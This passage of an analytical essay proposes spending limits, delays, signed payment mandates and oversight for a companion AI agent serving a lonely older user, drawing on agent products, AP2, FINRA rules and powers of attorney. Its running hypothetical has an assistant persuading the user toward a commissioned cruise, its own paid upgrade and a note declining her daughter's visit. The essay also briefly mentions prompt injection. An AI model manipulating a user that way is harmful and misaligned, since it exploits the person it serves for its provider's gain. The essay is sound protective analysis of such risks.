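Ruth's provider, the bank that issued her card, and Ruth herself can all do more to protect her than these laws require. They can limit what the assistant may do, no matter how the conversation goes.

### What three agents ask before acting

Companies already restrict their agents, mainly to prevent mistakes and *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions on a web page take control of an agent. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial or legal commitment, such as booking or paying. Permission to visit a website does not count as approval of what the agent does there. But in this browser ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat, so Ruth would answer in the same conversation that had made her want the cruise.

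Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a different approach to payments, in which Gemini may hand the last step back to the user. Gemini is also meant to ask before sending messages, so it would probably have shown Ruth the note to her daughter. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

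According to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Anthropic bans its browser agent from making purchases but places fewer limits on sending messages. In one version of the product, Claude by default checks its own actions for safety and asks the user only when it needs to. Anthropic advises users to supervise Claude closely when it sends messages in their name, but messages are not among the actions that always need permission. The safety check looks for dangers such as data theft, so a polite note declining a visit might well pass.

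None of these rules depends on who profits from an action.

### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard that any company can use. It relies on *mandates*, digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. AP2 has one mandate for the shop, which covers the order, and another for the companies that handle the payment. If Ruth is present, she sees the finished order and signs for it. If she wants the agent to buy something while she sleeps, the process has more steps, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out:

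1. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing Ruth's conditions, such as a budget and a permitted card, with an expiry time as short as the task allows.
2. Ruth reads and signs them on a "trusted surface," a screen designed to get her informed consent.
3. The agent finds a product, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents them along with Ruth's.
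5. The shop checks the order against her conditions, and the payment companies check the payment.
6. Both return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The trusted surface is the most useful part for a companion agent. It must run on deterministic code without a language model, so it cannot plead with Ruth or act hurt. The signatures also address what *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls "approval laundering," in which the agent executes something other than what the user approved.

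But the agent writes the mandates itself after working out what the user wants, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should work that out. If an assistant has spent three months making Ruth want a cruise, the mandate will prove only that she signed for one. A single company may also play every role in the protocol, so her provider could run the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet. Mandates also cover only payments, so the note to her daughter would not need one.

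### Seven limits and their weak points

A spending cap is the simplest limit. It stops large losses and runaway errors, whatever their cause, but it allows any purchase below the cap. A cap of $300 per payment would block a cruise but allow a $250 monthly plan, which costs $3,000 a year. The cap should therefore apply to the total a purchase commits the user to pay in its first year. It also works better if the bank enforces it, because the assistant's provider may profit from raising it.

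A list of permitted sellers restricts the agent to buying from businesses the user has approved, which keeps out most scams. But a marketplace such as Amazon is a single entry on the list and sells nearly everything, and Ruth's own provider would be on it from the first day because she already pays for a subscription. She could also add a new seller with a single approval.

Confirmation outside the conversation, such as on a plain screen or in the bank's own app, lets the user decide without the persona present. The assistant can't press Ruth as she decides, though she may already be persuaded. Some extra steps don't offer this protection. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to set a four-digit code that the customer speaks to confirm a purchase. The code can stop a grandchild from ordering toys, but the customer still gives it to the assistant that is selling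 to her.

A *cooling-off period* is either a delay before an action takes effect or a time in which the user can undo it. American law gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes, but not purchases made entirely online. A delay protects a user who is attached to the assistant better than a right to cancel does, because the action doesn't go ahead if she does nothing.

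Persuasion may not fade much during the delay. If the effect in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had faded at a constant rate, three days would have removed only 2% to 4% of it. Persuasion often fades fastest at first, so the real figure could be higher. A delay probably helps more by giving the user time to calm down, compare prices and talk to somebody. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites an experiment in which strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, made people more willing to buy falsely advertised items. The assistant would also have to avoid talking about ships while Ruth waits, or it could keep persuading her for three more evenings.

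Reversible actions let the assistant work quickly and repair mistakes later. It can book a refundable fare, save a draft, or archive an email instead of deleting it. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* reports that a customer has 24 hours to cancel an order Amazon's assistant placed automatically at a preset price. A request stays active for up to six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, so the order may arrive long after she stopped wanting the product. Reversibility works well against errors the user notices, but it does little for someone who still believes what the assistant told her. It also cannot take back a message that somebody has read.

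The most direct way to limit a provider's motive is to ban transactions that benefit the provider. A strict ban would stop the assistant from proposing or completing any purchase that paid its own company. That would end purchases inside Alexa+ advertisements, but it would also stop Amazon's assistant from reordering detergent from Amazon, a service many customers want. A milder ban would allow such a purchase if the user asked for it and the company gave up its commission. Neither version covers indirect benefits, such as the extra hours Ruth spends with the assistant if her daughter stays away.

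Requiring a second person's approval is the strongest limit in this section, because it brings in someone the assistant has not been talking to. It is also the most intrusive, and the user may not want anybody to know what they buy. The second person may also be unavailable or greedy. A notice inviting that person to call the user would take away less of the user's independence than a veto. Stockbrokers already use a similar arrangement.

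### Brokers, attorneys and their clients' money

FINRA, the non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms, requires them to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from every individual customer. A firm may call this person if it suspects exploitation or cannot reach the customer. The contact has no power over the account.

A firm may also place a temporary hold on a transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or has an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The hold lasts up to 15 business days at first and can reach 55 if the firm reports the case to the authorities. The firm must notify the customer and the trusted contact within two business days, but it may leave out anyone it suspects. If it restricts the whole account, it must still allow legitimate payments, such as regular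 bills.

The law firm Moore & Van Allen, citing FINRA, reports that holds have prevented losses of between $10,000 and $200,000. Those figures cover only successful holds, and there seems to be no count of customers whom a hold harmed. FINRA acknowledges that customers may miss investment opportunities or resent the loss of autonomy, but it cannot estimate how large these harms are.

In August 2026 FINRA proposed extending the longest hold to 145 business days and adding a "speed bump" of up to ten business days for customers of any age when a firm suspects fraud. As of December 1, FINRA's *Notices* listed no adoption of either change. The speed bump is meant to let the firm talk to the customer away from the fraudster's influence. That suits a companion's provider well when a stranger is pressing Ruth to move her pension, but not when the provider itself is selling to her, because the company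 placing the hold would be the one whose influence she needed to get away from. January's draft defined fraud as a scheme "perpetrated by a third party."

Brokerage rules separately address the broker's own conflicts of interest. FINRA restricts brokers from borrowing from their customers, and a broker generally needs the firm's permission to become a customer's heir or trustee unless the customer is a close relative. The firm can act as a check because the broker, not the firm, would receive the inheritance. With a companion agent, the money would go to the company that runs it, so any permission would have to come from outside that company.

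The closest human model for delegated authority is a power of attorney, a document that lets one person, the agent, handle the affairs of another, the principal. Many American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which an agent may make gifts of the principal's property only if the document expressly allows it. Even then, the usual limit is the annual gift tax exclusion, $19,000 per recipient in 2026. An agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant may not transfer the principal's property to himself unless the document permits it. In England and Wales, the agent, called an attorney, may make gifts only on customary occasions, such as birthdays, or to charities the principal might have supported, and the amount must be reasonable for someone of the principal's means. Larger gifts need a court's approval.

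These rules are useful because, by default, a general permission to handle somebody's money does not allow the agent to enrich themselves. That requires separate, explicit permission. If assistants followed this rule, Ruth's permission to "manage my bookings and bills" would never cover an upgrade to the provider's own plan. But the rules only control what an agent does alone, and Ruth approved the upgrade herself. Similarly, the mother in the English case against the Burbidges made her gifts herself, although her daughter held a power of attorney.

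### Separating the companion from the part that acts

A provider could build the assistant in two parts. Ruth would talk to the companion, which would have the assistant's name, voice and memories but no access to her card or outgoing messages. When she wanted something done, the companion would send a short request to a second process, which would have that access but no personality. The request might contain only "cruise, March, about $5,000." The second process would look for options and present the decision.

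For the cruise, it would show the price, the last date for a full refund, the $480 that the seller pays the provider (at the 10% rate assumed earlier), and two comparable trips from sellers that pay the provider nothing. The "Book" and "Don't book" buttons would be the same size. The companion would be notified that the request was closed but not that Ruth had refused, so it could not respond by acting hurt.

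Google has built a version of this for security in its Chrome browser, where a separate model examines each action the agent proposes and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, the checker sees only basic data about the action, which should make it hard for a malicious web page to fool. But the checker compares the action with the user's original goal, so if the companion had supplied that goal, booking the cruise would match it.

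Amazon is moving in the opposite direction. It promotes Alexa for Shopping by saying that what customers share with Alexa at home informs their shopping, and vice versa. Amazon's reason is convenience, which is a real benefit. If a process has no information about Ruth, she has to tell it again that she gets seasick or choose which facts to pass on.

The separation has other weaknesses. The provider still writes the software that picks the two comparable trips, so an outsider would have to audit it. Ruth can also leave the plain screen and ask the companion what she should do. The provider could have the companion decline to advise on a pending purchase, but Ruth might need someone to explain the cancellation terms. The second process should therefore be able to read a contract aloud and answer questions about it, in a voice she doesn't know.

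### Prompts that people stop reading

All of this assumes that Ruth reads what is on the screen. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 AI agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and thirteen used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user turned the prompts off, sometimes because a single session could produce hundreds. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

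One solution is to ask for approval less often and make each request more useful. *Options, Not Clicks* also tested a system that offers permissions with a defined boundary, and participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and saving the strongest warnings for actions that cannot be. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared ways of asking for approval and found that only screening by risk promised both few interruptions and good security. No product it examined had adopted that method, though Claude's automatic mode now comes close.

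The evidence comes mostly from people who use agents for technical work, where the problem is a harmful command rather than a user who wants something harmful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has people without a software background write plain-language rules for an agent that goes beyond their requests. Ruth's assistant wouldn't go beyond her requests, because it would get her to make them first. No published trial seems to have tested a delay, or a separate process for carrying out actions, on people attached to an assistant. A suitable trial would let participants spend their own money, randomly assign half of them a one-night wait, and ask everyone a month later whether they were glad of what they had bought.

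Tomasz Hollanek, a technology ethicist at Cambridge, is working with developers of companion apps to add pauses and checks, according to The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked*. Until someone measures the results, developers can only guess how long a pause should be.

### A permission policy for Ruth

Ruth could adopt the policy below in her first week, before she grows attached to the assistant. The amounts are invented, and each includes all the spending a purchase would commit her to in its first year. "Plain screen" means the separate process without a persona.

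| Action | What the assistant may do | Wait | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular bills and prescriptions | Pay without asking | None | Ask if a bill rises by more than 20% |
| Orders from sellers on her list | Spend up to $100 an order and $500 a month | None | None |
| Other purchases up to $200 | Buy after she confirms on the plain screen | None | None |
| Purchases from $200 to $1,000 | Buy after she confirms | Until 10 the next morning | No wait for urgent travel, medical care or repairs |
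| Purchases over $1,000 | Buy after she confirms twice, with an offer to call her friend Joan in between | Three days | The same, up to $2,000 |
| Purchases that pay the provider a commission | Never suggest them; buy at her request if the provider gives up the commission | As the price requires | None |
| The provider's own products | Nothing; she can buy them on her account page | As the price requires | None |
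| Personal messages | Draft them; she reads both sides of the exchange on the plain screen and sends them | Until 10 the next morning if the message turns down company | No wait if the visit is sooner |

Ruth can tighten any limit immediately, but loosening one takes a week. Her bank enforces the $1,000 threshold, so the provider cannot remove it on its own. Joan can give an opinion but has no veto, as in supported decision-making.

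Under the policy, the assistant could not have suggested the cruise, because the seller pays commission. If Ruth had asked for a cruise herself, she would have seen the alternatives on the plain screen, waited three days without hearing about ships, and perhaps talked to Joan. On the fourth day she might still have booked it, for $4,800 or less. The policy provides no way to tell whether she really wants to go. It also would not stop an assistant from speaking fondly of the sea every evening without ever mentioning a cruise, though without a commission the provider would have less reason to allow that.

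The assistant could not have sold Ruth the $250 plan, but she could have found it on her account page, listed with its first-year cost of $3,000 and a comparison with her old plan. She would then have had three days to decide whether the new features were worth the price.

The note to Ruth's daughter would have waited overnight, and in the morning Ruth would have seen her daughter's question above the refusal the assistant had written. She might still have sent it, because people sometimes want a quiet weekend. She could also have phoned her daughter, which no rule delays. None of the seven limits was designed for family messages, but waiting a night does little harm here and may be the most useful limit in the table.

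The policy would also delay harmless purchases. Suppose Ruth finds a $1,150 fare to visit her sister, in a sale that ends in two days. She found it herself, nobody pays a commission, and the visit would do her good. The trip isn't urgent, so the assistant makes her wait three days. By then the fare is $1,390, so the trip costs her $240 more, and the delay hasn't protected her from anything.

An exception for bookings Ruth can cancel free throughout the wait would help with many hotels, but not with this fare. Airlines in the United States generally have to offer only 24 hours of free cancellation, or a 24-hour hold, on tickets booked at least a week ahead. Ruth should decide whether to shorten every wait to one day, which would save the fare but leave her less time to think about a cruise.

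### Who decides that a user is vulnerable

Ruth's policy works without anybody calling her vulnerable, because she chose it. Any provider could offer such settings to all its customers. Many people would never open the settings page, but FINRA's experience with trusted contacts suggests that more would choose settings if asked. In a 2024 survey, 42% of American investors had named a trusted contact. Of those who had not, 81% did not recall being asked, and 49% were willing to name one. If all of those willing did, the share would rise to about 68%.

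People who choose their limits in advance can still misjudge themselves. A confident 60-year-old may refuse every limit and become lonely at 70. The yearly review suggested earlier would let him reconsider, though by then he might be asking the assistant what to choose.

A relative may notice changes that the user misses. OpenAI already lets parents switch off the cloud browser for a linked teenager's account. An adult's children should not get that control without the adult's consent, since some relatives exploit older adults. A son who wants his mother's savings might have her declared vulnerable so that every purchase has to go through him. The brokerage rules guard against this fairly well, because a trusted contact can raise concerns but cannot access the money, and the firm can bypass a contact it suspects. A provider could also let Ruth replace her contact without the contact's agreement,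 and discuss a relative's report with her before imposing any limit.

The remaining option is for software to infer vulnerability from the conversation, as OpenAI's does for self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do in under an hour. If notified, the contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but sees none of the chat.

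The feature does not cover spending, and extending it would be difficult. A threat of suicide is usually recognizable in the text, but a widow excited about planning a cruise sounds the same whether or not somebody has manipulated her. OpenAI has published no false-alarm rate, and in the earlier example a fairly accurate detector still flagged more independent users than dependent ones. Human review would reduce the errors, but strangers would then read private conversations, such as a widow's about her dead husband.

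A detector's loneliness score would also be valuable to companies that sell cruises, so the provider may be tempted to use it for marketing. The provider should keep the score out of advertising and recommendations and use it only to offer protection. If the detector flags Ruth, the plain screen could offer her a longer wait on large purchases, which she could decline. A mistaken offer would be mildly annoying, but much easier to forgive than a frozen card.

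Sometimes offering help is not enough, as when a user is about to send her savings to a stranger. A short hold on the payment then seems justified, provided a person reviews it quickly, she can appeal, and her bills still go through. Her purchases are often better evidence of a problem than what she confides. A bank with no access to her chats would still find a first payment to an unknown seller suspicious if she made it at three in the morning for ten times her usual amount.

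### The people who need delegation most

Limits on an assistant most affect the users it helps most. If an assistant must wait three days before buying a plane ticket, a user who sees well and types quickly can buy it on the airline's website instead. A blind man with arthritis may have no other practical way to buy it and would have to wait. Limits can also affect poorer users more. FinRegLab, a non-profit research center, is studying AI agents for personal finance because they might bring advice to households that cannot afford a professional. A rule that made these agents less helpful would hurt those households more than people who have an accountant.

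The objection is a good reason not to impose delays on people because they are disabled or old, but a weaker argument against limits on the provider. The assistant could still run all of the blind man's errands under a ban on commissions or a rule against selling him its own upgrades. Such rules would probably raise some prices, so a cheaper version paid for by labeled advertising might have to remain available for people who prefer it.

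When a limit slows users down, its details matter more than the principle behind it. The plain screen has to work by voice, in the user's language, and with or without a caregiver present, as he prefers. He should be able to exempt whole categories in advance, such as taxis, medicines and anything his employer reimburses.

Requiring a second person's opinion is the hardest limit to make fair, because the loneliest users have no one like Joan to ask. FINRA runs a telephone helpline where older investors and their families can ask about possible exploitation. Providers could jointly pay for a similar line for users of companion agents, with staff who earn nothing from what callers buy. If Ruth were considering a $4,800 cruise, she could discuss it for ten minutes with someone whose only job is to ask callers about their purchases.
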